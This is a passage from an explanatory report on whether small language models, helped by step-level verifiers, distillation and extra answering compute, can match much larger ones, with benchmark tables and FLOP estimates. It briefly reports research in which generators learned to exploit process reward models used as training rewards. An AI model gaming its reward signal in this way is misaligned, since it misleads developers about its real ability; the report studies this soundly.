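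The 4B model matched its 685B teacher only when it also used repeated refinement, in which it writes several attempts, summarizes them and tries again. This took about two million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt. The larger models were scored without this procedure. DeepSeekMath-V2 has its own method of checking and rewriting proofs, which would presumably raise its score too.

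The comparison with Qwen3-235B-Thinking is fairer, because neither model uses refinement and both belong to the same family. With a single attempt, QED-Nano beat the larger model on both proof tests and came within three points of it on final answers. But the 235B model had no comparable training in writing proofs. The result shows that specialized training can help more than a large increase in size on a task that general training covers poorly.

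The automated grader could also have inflated the small model's score, since Gemini 3 Pro both graded the test and wrote the training rubrics. An experienced human evaluator examined a sample of the proofs, agreed with the grader on most problems, and found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit the grader. But the evaluator rejected one proof that the grader had scored much higher, citing an algebraic error and too many gaps.

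### Small models trained mostly on answers

VibeThinker-3B has the largest size ratio of any case here, but very little of its training involved feedback on steps. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese company Sina Weibo started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and trained it to imitate reasoning by larger teacher models. The team discarded examples with wrong answers, failed code or obviously invalid steps, and this filtering was the closest the main training came to supervising the reasoning process.

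Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers to mathematics and science problems, as well as code that passed its tests. The reward was normally 1 for success and 0 for failure, and problems the model solved about half the time counted most. A later stage added a small bonus for shorter correct solutions. Training used rubrics only at the end, for open-ended requests with no single right response.

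| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Kimi K2.5 (1T) | GLM-5 (744B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 95.8 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 97.9 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 76.4 | 78.3 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| OJBench (harder programming) | 38.6 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 86.0 |

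The 3B model matches DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME and is slightly behind it on three other tests, though it has less than half a percent of the parameters. It matches Kimi K2.5, which is 333 times larger, only on the AIME, and it falls well behind all three larger models on OJBench. Most of the larger models' scores come from their developers' reports or public leaderboards, so the test conditions may differ.

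The size ratio also depends on whether one counts all of a model's parameters or only those it uses for each word. Qwen3.5-397B has 132 times as many parameters as VibeThinker-3B but uses only 17B per word, which is less than six times the small model's total. Xu and colleagues list Qwen3.5-397B's scores on five of these six tests, and it beat VibeThinker-3B on all of them except the AIME.

Good results on published tests can reflect training on similar problems, so Xu and colleagues also tested VibeThinker-3B on eight programming contests held on LeetCode between April 25 and May 31, 2026. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* reports that the contests took place after training had ended. The model made four independent attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of the 128 submissions passed every hidden test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128,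 GPT-5.2 passed 122, Kimi K2.5 passed 116 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111.

This is good evidence against simple memorization. It is weaker evidence about the ranking, because there were only 32 problems and most of the models solved most of them. The larger models' results seem to come from a public leaderboard, so Xu and colleagues could not give every model the same amount of time to reason.

VibeThinker-3B can also check parts of its own reasoning while answering. It writes 32 solutions, extracts five important claims from each and tries to refute them. It then takes a weighted vote among the answers, where each solution's weight is the share of its claims that were not refuted, raised to the fifth power. A solution with one refuted claim gets a weight of 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33. This raised the score on HMMT from 89.3 to 95.4 and on the AIME from 94.3 to 97.1. Those gains are over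 a single attempt, however, and an ordinary majority vote among 32 solutions would probably have helped too.

DeepSeek got no meaningful gains from answer-only training in a 7B model, which suggested that small models might need step feedback. However, VibeThinker-3B shows that a 3B model can learn a great deal from answers if it first imitates a larger model's good reasoning.

In *OpenMedEval*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 open models on 326,100 multiple-choice medical questions. Phi4-Reasoning-14B averaged 73.1% and beat Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which is 29 times larger. Bi and colleagues attribute the Phi model's strength to high-quality synthetic training data, so the result is evidence for reasoning training in general, not for step labels.

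The evidence is also narrower than the average suggests. The two models practically tied on English questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, at 95.5% and 95.0%. The difference came from Chinese-language exams, which supplied 99.9% of all the questions. The Phi model scored 72.5% on these exams and the Llama model scored 52.0%. Llama-3.1 is mainly an English model, which may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-235B, built for both languages, scored only 55.1% on the Chinese exams.

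### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues infer from VibeThinker-3B's results that reasoning fits into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many. They suggest that reasoning reuses a small set of skills, such as searching, checking conditions and correcting mistakes, whereas facts have to be stored individually. The model scored 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That is 12 to 17 points behind the three large models above, which seems to fit this view.

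Other models' scores in the same report make the inference doubtful. Qwen3.5-4B, which is almost as small, scored 76.2% on GPQA-Diamond, higher than the 30B Nemotron-3-Nano (73.0%) and the 106B GLM-4.5-Air (75.0%). The 14B Phi4-Reasoning-Plus scored 81.9%, slightly above a 671B version of DeepSeek-R1. VibeThinker-3B's low score may therefore be due as much to starting from a coding model and training mostly on mathematics and programming as to its small size.

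The Qwen3.5 models allow a more direct test, because they show what size does when the developers and general training approach stay the same:

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gain from size | VibeThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 76.2 | 88.4 | 12.2 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 62.0 | 83.6 | 21.6 | 80.2 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 48.7 | 80.9 | 32.2 | 76.4 |

The 397B model gained much more in programming and mathematics than on the knowledge test. If reasoning needed fewer parameters than knowledge, we would expect the opposite, though points on different tests aren't strictly comparable. VibeThinker-3B shows that specialized training can make up for most of the missing size on reasoning tests. Nobody has shown that equally intensive training in science wouldn't do the same on GPQA-Diamond.

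Another way to test the idea is to supply the facts separately. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) tested Google's Gemma models on questions from PubMedQA, each of which can be answered from the abstract of a particular medical paper. They used several prompts, with and without the abstract.

The results for the medically trained versions support the hypothesis. Without the abstract, the best score was 50.0% for the 27B model and 40.1% for the 4B model. With the abstract, the best scores were 77.4% and 76.5%, so the larger model had almost no advantage once both had the facts. But the general-purpose versions had nearly equal best scores even without the abstract, at 42.1% and 40.1%, so there was little difference in knowledge for the abstract to remove.

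The same study found a large and lasting gap between the model sizes on MIRAGE, a broader collection of 7,663 biomedical questions given without any supporting text. The medically trained 27B model reached 80.1% when the researchers made it reason at length, while the 4B version never exceeded 50.6%. More reasoning evidently could not make up for whatever the smaller model lacked. Bi and colleagues' error analysis is consistent with this. Language models used to judge the wrong answers attributed 42% of the reasoning models' mistakes and 35% of the general-purpose models' mistakes to missing knowledge, although Bi and colleagues call these figures exploratory.

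A small model can still hold a lot of knowledge when developers train it for a particular field. Otherwise, the 14B Phi model could not have tied with a 405B model on the American licensing exam. The evidence suggests that better reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned, but that training strongly affects how many facts a small model can hold. This is a more modest claim than Xu and colleagues make.

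### How small is too small?

Step feedback can only reinforce or select good reasoning that the model can write at least sometimes. This probably explains why PROSE did worse than selection at 1.7B parameters (61.4% to 63.3%) but better at 4B (73.4% to 68.5%). Fan and colleagues explain that selection needs only one good solution among 16, whereas training has to make good solutions common. They estimate that training becomes the better use of a verifier at roughly 4B.

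At 1.7B, training compares better with selection once the verifier's parameters are counted. Selection needs the 8B verifier for every question, so it uses 9.7B parameters to answer, while the trained model uses 1.7B and is only two points less accurate. Training on step scores also beat training on majority answers by more than five points at this size. PROSE was less accurate than selection on three of the four collections but more accurate on the fourth, DDXPlus, by 87.1% to 81.0%.

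Asking a small model to show its steps can even make it worse. On MIRAGE, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula compared a prompt for a direct answer with one that asked the model to reason step by step first:

| Gemma 3 model | Direct answer | Step by step | Best score with forced longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 34.6% | 27.7% | 46.2% |
| 4B | 44.1% | 40.2% | 51.7% |
| 27B | 55.3% | 58.4% | 66.8% |

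The last column shows results from a method that repeatedly prompts the model to reflect until its reasoning reaches a set length. The method helped all three models, and the 1B model with long reasoning beat the 4B model answering directly. So the small models could benefit from reasoning, but their first short attempts often made them miss questions they would otherwise have got right.

This experiment included no step-level feedback, and size was not the only cause of the harm. On PubMedQA without the abstract, step-by-step prompting also hurt both 27B models, lowering the medically trained one from 43.3% to 35.3%. Step-by-step reasoning seems risky whenever a model lacks the knowledge or skill the question requires, as small models more often do.

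No single minimum size fits all of these results. SAPO improved a 0.5B model on grade-school mathematics, where even a very small model sometimes writes a sound solution. PROSE needed a larger model to beat selection on most of the medical exams, where a model must also know the relevant facts. Before paying for step labels, a developer can test a small model by sampling solutions from it and checking how often at least one is sound.

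## Can a small model guided step by step while it answers overtake a much larger one?

A process reward model can also steer a small generator while it answers, without further training of the generator. In the best-known test, a guided 3B model solved more mathematics problems than a 405B model. But the 405B model answered each problem only once, and the published compute figures appear to leave out the reward model. With a 7B reward model included, the small system takes more computation to run than the large one. Guidance helps weak generators most, and the reward model's quality limits how much it can help.

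### A 3B model against a 405B model

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested generators from 0.5B to 72B with seven process reward models from 1.5B to 72B. They used best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search. In ordinary beam search, all the surviving partial solutions may descend from the same early step. Diverse verifier tree search prevents this by splitting the budget among independent searches. With a budget of 16 and four candidates per step, it runs four searches, and each keeps only its best candidate at every step.

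For each generator, Liu and colleagues report a "compute-optimal" strategy, meaning the search settings most likely to give the right answer for a particular generator, verifier and problem. Its formula depends on the correct answer, which a real user would not have. If they used the test problems to choose the settings, the scores are somewhat too high.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. MATH-500 is the set of 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues used.

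| Model | How it answered | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | guided | 66.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | guided, budget of 512 | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | guided | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | once | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | once | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | guided | 95.2 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | once | 97.3 | 79.8 |

The guided 3B model beat a model 135 times its size on both tests, though it led by only two problems out of 30 on the AIME. Liu and colleagues report that the largest such ratio in earlier work, including Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute*, was 23.

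The 1B model in the paper's title needed a budget of 512 to beat the 405B model on MATH-500. At that budget it solved only three AIME problems, compared with five at the smaller budget and seven for the 405B model. It also relied on a 32B model to extract its final answers, because it didn't always mark them in the requested format.

Majority voting over extra attempts alone raised the 3B model's score on MATH-500 from 41.4% to 58.4%, still 13 points behind the 405B model. Guidance from a verifier added another 17 points, or 20 according to a second table in the same paper, which gives the guided score as 78.2%. This is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the verifier had to score steps, because Liu and colleagues tested no outcome reward models.

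They also claim that a guided 7B model beats DeepSeek-R1. By their figures, it scored higher than R1 on the AIME but lower on MATH-500. The 7B model had learned from 800,000 solutions that R1 helped to produce, and in this comparison it had many attempts at each problem while R1 had one.

### Adding the verifier to the bill

The main results table omits the verifier used for each score, but another table lists it for Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 91.0% of MATH-500 with a 72B verifier and 88.0% with a 7B one. Liu and colleagues use the 91.0% figure to compare generators of different sizes, so their "7B" result comes from a system with 79B parameters.

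They estimate that answering took 3.07 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP for the guided 3B model and 4.25 × 10<sup>17</sup> for the 405B model, which would make the small model about 28% cheaper. They list these costs by generator and don't mention the verifier. If the figures cover only the generator, its output follows from the usual approximation that a model uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token:

tokens written = 3.07 × 10<sup>17</sup> ÷ (2 × 3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 51 million

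A verifier with P parameters that reads each of these tokens once uses another 2 × P × 51 million FLOP. The table adds this to the generator's compute.

| Verifier | Verifier's FLOP | Total FLOP | Compared with the 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | – | 3.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.7 times |
| 1.5B | 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.1 times |
| 7B | 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.4 times |
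| 72B | 7.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 18 times |

A 72B verifier alone would use about 17 times as much computation as the 405B model. This estimate uses rounded model sizes and leaves out the problem text and the extra computation needed to attend to long passages. It also assumes that the verifier stores its earlier work; rereading the whole partial solution after every step would take more computation. But if Liu and colleagues did include the verifier in their figures, the small system used less computation than the large one.

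*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses essentially the same formula, but adds up the parameters of every model involved. It also considers a much smaller kind of verifier, a "probe" with only 19 million parameters. At that size, checking takes almost no compute compared with writing.

Even with a 7B verifier, the small system keeps a clear advantage in memory. At two bytes per parameter, its two models take up 20 gigabytes, compared with 810 for the 405B model. A user with one good graphics card might therefore accept 2.4 times the arithmetic.

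The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 has a different problem, which is that Liu and colleagues seem to have counted all 671B of R1's parameters, though only 37B are active for each token. They estimate that R1 used about five times as much computation to answer as the guided 7B model (4.03 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP against 8.15 × 10<sup>17</sup>). R1's figure corresponds to a plausible 6,000 or so tokens per problem if all its parameters are counted, but an implausible 100,000 or so if only the active ones are.

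Counting only the active parameters reduces R1's inference computation to about 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. On that count, the guided 7B model used 3.7 times as much computation as R1, excluding any verifier. The same correction reduces R1's pretraining computation from 79 times that of the 7B model to about four times.

### When both models get help

Liu and colleagues also guided larger generators, which allows a more even comparison. This table shows MATH-500 scores for models in the Qwen2.5 family.

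| Generator | One answer | Majority voting | Guided | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 | 29.2 |
| 1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 | 17.2 |
| 3B | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 10.6 |
| 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 7.4 |
| 14B | 80.2 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 5.4 |
| 32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 3.6 |
| 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 4.6 |

Without guidance, the 72B model led the 7B model by 7 points. When both were guided, the lead shrank to 0.8 points, or four problems. Every guided model from 7B up scored about 91%, so the test or the verifier may be limiting the scores, and the small gap is weak evidence that generator size hardly matters under guidance. With a 72B verifier, much of the judgment also comes from a large model, even when the generator is small.

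The best evidence for the small system comes from a 7B generator paired with the smaller, 7B verifier. With 14B parameters in all, this pair scored 88.0%, slightly more than the 72B model with majority voting (87.2%). Both systems made many attempts. However, the 72B generator could use a 7B verifier too, and Liu and colleagues report that such a verifier works well with it.

Guidance was less effective on harder problems. Even with the 72B verifier, Qwen2.5-7B solved 36.7% of AIME problems. The 7B model trained on R1's solutions solved 63.3% with one attempt and no verifier.

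A small model can overtake a larger one even without a step verifier when only the small one gets time to reason. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. On WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, a 4B model that reasoned several times and took a majority vote scored 74.3%, while a 32B model from the same family scored 66.0% when answering directly. But when the 32B model reasoned once, it scored 79.4%. It was also faster, averaging 12 seconds per question across the benchmarks, compared with 45 for the small model's vote.

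### Why the choice of verifier matters

Beam search relies on the verifier at every step, so a poor verifier can do more damage there than in best-of-N. When Liu and colleagues searched with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the Qwen and Skywork verifiers improved accuracy substantially as the budget grew, but Math-Shepherd and two verifiers from the RLHFlow project did worse than majority voting. Liu and colleagues think these weaker verifiers misjudged Llama's solutions because they were trained on solutions from other generators.

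In one example, the task was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With one RLHFlow verifier guiding the search, the generator answered 660, which contains a 6. The verifier gave the step that produced this number 0.87, its highest score in the solution. With the other RLHFlow verifier, the same generator reached the correct answer, 2220, but its solution was almost three times as long. The second verifier had also been trained on longer examples, which may have biased it toward longer solutions.

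Across verifiers, accuracy on MATH rose with the ability to find errors in steps. The fitted curve is

accuracy = 7.66 × log(X) + 44.31

where X measures that ability. If the logarithm is natural, doubling X adds about five points.

The best search method also depended on the generator. Small generators did better when the verifier chose each step, except on easy problems, where best-of-N was better. With a 72B generator, best-of-N was best at every level of difficulty. A strong model usually writes sound steps without help, so there is less to gain from letting an imperfect verifier prune them.

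### The limit set by wrong answers that pass

More attempts can't remove a verifier's mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a generator is right with probability q on each attempt, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

P(right | accepted) = q / (q + 0.05 × (1 − q))

For a generator that is right 20% of the time, this is 0.20 / 0.24, or 83%. For one that is right 80% of the time, it is 99%. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept an answer but leaves these percentages unchanged. If a larger model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, the 20% generator cannot match it with this verifier.

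Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming tasks. As verifiers, they used the limited unit tests that come with two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers then checked the accepted programs with much more thorough tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they included only whole numbers.

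Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often, and for several models even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues suspect this is because weaker models understand the tasks less well. But the formula would produce the same pattern even if wrong programs from weak and strong models passed the tests equally often.

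Retrying until an answer passes can also make the accepted answers worse on average. The generator solves easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to problems it can hardly solve. In a hypothetical case with the same verifier, the generator is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 1% of the time on the other half.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Accepted answers that are right |
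|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 2.7% | 51.8% | 94% |
| 2 | 50.2% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 91% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 58.1% | 41.9% | 0% | 58% |

Accuracy keeps rising with more attempts, but mostly alongside new wrong answers. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the best limit here is two attempts. In the programming experiment, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five or fewer attempts for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for mistakes was smaller, the best limit was often much higher for the Code Llama models, because their wrong answers accumulated more slowly.

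The result applies only partly to process reward models (PRMs). Unit tests accept or reject each program, whereas a PRM ranks solutions, so a system can require a higher score as it draws more samples. This fails when wrong solutions also get top scores, and a larger search is more likely to find one. Liu and colleagues found some. In one geometry problem, the generator treated a short side of a right triangle as the longest side and got 10 instead of about 7.1. The PRM gave the faulty step 0.90 and the final answer 0.99.

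### Who gains most from guidance?

More recent work confirms that small generators benefit most. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a 14B verifier called uPRM without step labels or an answer key. They took solutions and inserted a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself. A general 14B model then supplied the probability of each sign. For a first error at step j, the score is

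S(j) = log p(+ after step 1) + … + log p(+ after step j − 1) + log p(− after step j)

The training rewards uPRM for choosing error positions that the general model scores highly. The general model judges several solutions together, which makes its scores more reliable. On ProcessBench, uPRM averaged an F1 of 48, compared with 37 for the same general model judging each solution separately, but still well below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's 73.5.

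Gadetsky and colleagues compared uPRM with majority voting on three mathematics tests, using up to 256 solutions per problem. With diverse verifier tree search, uPRM beat voting by 6.9 percentage points for a 1B Llama generator and 4.4 points for a 1.5B Qwen generator. uPRM helped generators of 7B to 14B less, and the tree search made their results worse. The largest gain came from a verifier 14 times the size of the generator, so the experiment does not show whether a 1B verifier would have helped a 1B generator.

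As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a verifier's skill at finding errors made little difference when it only had to choose among finished solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten verifiers each pick one of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%, with uPRM at 60.1%. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1%, so all ten missed most of the available improvement.

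The same verifier was unusually hard to exploit as a training reward. Cheng and colleagues had seen generators exploit the PRM in every run that used PRM rewards alone. Using the same training method, Gadetsky and colleagues completed training for two mathematics models, 1.5B and 7B, with only uPRM's rewards. A version of the verifier trained on human labels failed within 50 rounds for the 7B model. However, a general-purpose 7B model eventually learned to exploit uPRM, and the researchers have not fully explained the difference.

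### Combining votes with step scores

Majority voting is a demanding baseline because it needs only the samples. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang et al., 2025) compared it with picking the solution that a process reward model (PRM) scored highest, using 32 solutions to each MATH problem. Across 25 pairings of five generators and five verifiers, PRM selection beat voting in 17, tied in one and lost in seven. Five of the losses involved the same verifier, which was trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

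Voting ignores the quality of the reasoning, while best-of-N ignores agreement among solutions. Kuang and colleagues derive a way to use both. If solutions are independent and the possible answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is a weighted vote in which a solution with score p gets the weight

w = ln[P(p | right) / P(p | wrong)] + ln[q × (m − 1) / (1 − q)]

The first term measures how much more common the score is among right solutions than wrong ones. The second depends on the generator's accuracy on the problem (q) and the number of different answers (m).

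The weight can be negative, so a badly reasoned solution can count against its answer. Suppose q is 0.4 and there are five answers, which makes the second term 0.98. Three solutions answer 12, and each has a score four times as common among wrong solutions as among right ones, so each gets a weight of −0.41, for a total of −1.2. One solution answers 18, with a score three times as common among right solutions as among wrong ones, and gets a weight of 2.1. The system submits 18, although majority voting would have chosen 12.

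Nobody knows these probabilities for a new problem, so Kuang and colleagues approximate them with a function that is positive above a cutoff score and negative below it. They set the cutoff for each pair of models using problems with known answers. The table shows average accuracy over the five generators.

| Verifier | Majority voting | Highest score | Vote weighted by raw scores | Vote with calibrated weights |
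|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Calibrated weights gave the best average with every verifier, though with the weakest verifier they barely beat voting. The last row has a different voting score, which suggests that its results come from a somewhat different set of solutions and can be compared only with each other. Even so, the 1.5B verifier improved on voting by more than six points. With a verifier this small, the guided 3B Llama model would take about as much compute to run as the 405B model.

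Across a larger set of 35 pairings, the calibrated vote beat the ordinary weighted vote while using 37% of the samples on one set of MATH problems and 21% on another. This reduction would help a developer who can collect solved problems similar to the ones users will ask. The weights also transferred fairly well between subjects. On multiple-choice questions in 11 fields, weights calibrated on one subject averaged 58.2% on the others, compared with 57.6% for raw scores and 54.4% for majority voting.

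A verifier may be more useful for steering the search than for choosing the final answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, a plain majority vote scored 86.8% with Skywork-PRM-7B and 87.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The best rule that used step scores to choose the answer added only 0.2 points in each case. A plain vote doesn't use these scores, so the 0.8-point gap between verifiers could arise only if they had already influenced which solutions the generator wrote.

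### Small verifiers that reason first

A verifier can use more computation to reason instead of having more parameters. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduced ThinkPRM, which writes out a check of the solution before it judges the steps. ThinkPRM learned from only 1,000 written checks, yet it did better than the same base model trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K to give scores directly. *GenPRM* (2025) describes a similar verifier that can also run code to test a step. It checks each step several times and averages the resulting probabilities that the step is correct.

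A small verifier that writes out its checks can use more computation than a larger one that only reads the solution. An ordinary 72B verifier reads each token of a solution once. A 7B verifier does about the same amount of arithmetic if it reads the solution and then writes nine tokens for each one it read. If it writes eight checks, each twice as long as the solution, it does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the 72B verifier. Writing is also slower than reading, because a model has to produce tokens one after another.

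Writing out its reasoning before judging an answer doesn't always make a verifier more accurate. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained two verifiers from the same 14B model, and the one that wrote out its reasoning scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 67.5 for the one that didn't. Both scored lower than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is half their size but started from a model specialized in mathematics. *T1* (2025) notes that earlier work had not thoroughly studied how verification changes with a model's size, so it is hard to say how many parameters written reasoning can replace in a verifier.

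A developer with a reasoning verifier also has to divide computation between generating new solutions and checking existing ones. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) finds that, as total computation grows, the number of solutions should increase 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. Whether a small model can match a larger one with a fixed amount of computation therefore depends on this division as well as on the models' sizes. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell and colleagues report that a small model can beat one 14 times larger with equal computation, but only on problems the small model already solves some of the time.

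## Which route is cheaper once training, checking and answering are all counted?

A small model trained with step feedback can take much less computation to use than a large one, because it can answer once, without a verifier. The advantage is smaller if it needs many attempts and a verifier for every question. It then saves computation mainly when the questions are fairly easy or there are few of them. In both cases, the small model has often relied on a larger one, whose computation published comparisons rarely include.

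### The full bill

The two approximations used earlier cover most of the computation, in FLOP:

- **Training:** 6 × parameters × training tokens
- **Answering:** 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter to work out how each parameter should change.

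Process supervision requires extra compute to label steps, train a verifier and run it. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, labelled steps with rollouts from a model in Google's PaLM 2 family. They took 16 solutions to each training problem and ran 16 rollouts from every step. The table below applies this recipe to 12,000 problems and a hypothetical 5B model, and compares the compute required with that of a 70B model. It assumes that both models are pretrained on a trillion tokens, that each solution has ten steps of 100 tokens, and that the verifier starts as a copy of the small model.

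| Cost | How often | 5B model with verifier (FLOP) | 70B model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | once | 3.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Step labels from rollouts | once | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | – |
| Training the verifier | once | 5.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | – |
| Writing a solution | every attempt | 1.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Scoring a solution | every attempt | 1.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | – |

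Producing the labels takes less than half a percent of the computation used to pretrain the small model. That is still as much computation as writing 14 million solutions, so a developer with few users could use more on labels than on answers. If people label the steps, most of the cost is wages.

Step labels may also have to be produced again for each new generator, because a verifier trained on one generator's solutions may fail on another's. Snell and colleagues first tried PRM800K's human labels of GPT-4 solutions, but the resulting verifier was easy to exploit even with best-of-N. They then trained their own verifier using rollouts, but it worked less well on a version of PaLM 2 trained to revise its answers. For that version they used an outcome reward model, because new step labels would have taken too many resources to produce.

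### How many attempts can the small model afford?

Snell and colleagues worked out how much extra computation a small model can use while answering before it costs as much as a larger one. Suppose the small model has N parameters, reads D tokens in pretraining and would write T tokens over its lifetime if it answered every question once. A model M times larger reads and writes the same amounts. If the small model multiplies its answering computation by k, the two cost the same when

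6ND + k × 2NT = M × (6ND + 2NT)

Dividing by 2NT, and writing R for T/D, gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term reflects the larger model's higher cost per answer. The second is the saving on pretraining, spread over all the answers, so it shrinks as use grows. For a model 14 times larger, as in the invented example, the rule gives:

| R | Questions answered, at 1,000 tokens each | Solutions per question | Solutions per question, with scoring |
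|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 160 million | 258 | 129 |
| 0.79 | 790 million | 63 | 32 |
| 22 | 22 billion | 16 | 8 |

Each value in the last column is half the one in the column before it because a verifier as large as the generator doubles the compute needed for each solution. Snell and colleagues counted only the compute used to generate solutions.

"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" compared a PaLM 2 model with one about 14 times larger on 500 MATH problems, keeping total computation for pretraining and answering equal. The problems were sorted into five levels by how often the smaller model solved them. The smaller model either searched with a process reward model or revised its own answers, using the settings that worked best at each level, while the larger model answered once. Extra computation while answering usually worked better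 on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on fairly hard ones when the model was lightly used. The larger model was usually better on hard problems or under heavy use. On the hardest fifth of problems, more searching didn't help much.

The comparison by Snell and colleagues favors the small model in two ways. First, it leaves out the computation used to sort the problems by difficulty, which took 2,048 solutions per problem, eight times the largest search budget they tested. They acknowledged this and suggested training a model to predict difficulty directly. Second, they gave the larger model no more training text than the small one. Splitting the same computation better between size and text would probably have produced a stronger large model. However, verifiers have improved since 2024, which should help the small model.

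The rule also adds the pretraining that the larger model would have needed to the small model's budget. This makes sense for a company deciding which model to build, but someone choosing between two finished models saves nothing on pretraining, so only the first term remains. The small model can then write 14 solutions per question, or seven if a verifier of the same size scores them.

### What checking adds

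A verifier can be much smaller than the generator. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) paired a 32B reasoning model with a 1.5B verifier that reads a solution and outputs one score. Writing 32 solutions to a problem from the 2025 AIME took 2.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and 24 minutes on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Scoring them added 2% to the computation and took less than two seconds.

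This was an outcome reward model, and it read only the finished write-up, not the long reasoning before it. A process reward model of the same size would have to read all the reasoning, but that would still add only about 5% by the parameter formula.

The scores were useful mainly in combination with a vote. A single solution was right 51.9% of the time. Majority voting over 32 solutions raised accuracy to 66.6%, while picking the solution with the highest score reached only 60.8%. The best rule that combined votes and scores reached 69.1%, a gain of 2.5 points over voting alone for very little extra computation. Voting's gain of 14.7 points over a single solution had required generating 32 times as much text.

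Verifiers that write out their reasoning use far more computation. When a 32B verifier wrote one critique of each solution, checking took over 50% more computation than writing the solutions. Two critiques per solution took 57 minutes. This method beat the low-computation scores only when the total budget exceeded about 2.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, slightly more than it takes to write 32 solutions.

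*When To Solve, When To Verify* gives a formula for the whole cost when the generator and verifier both have P parameters:

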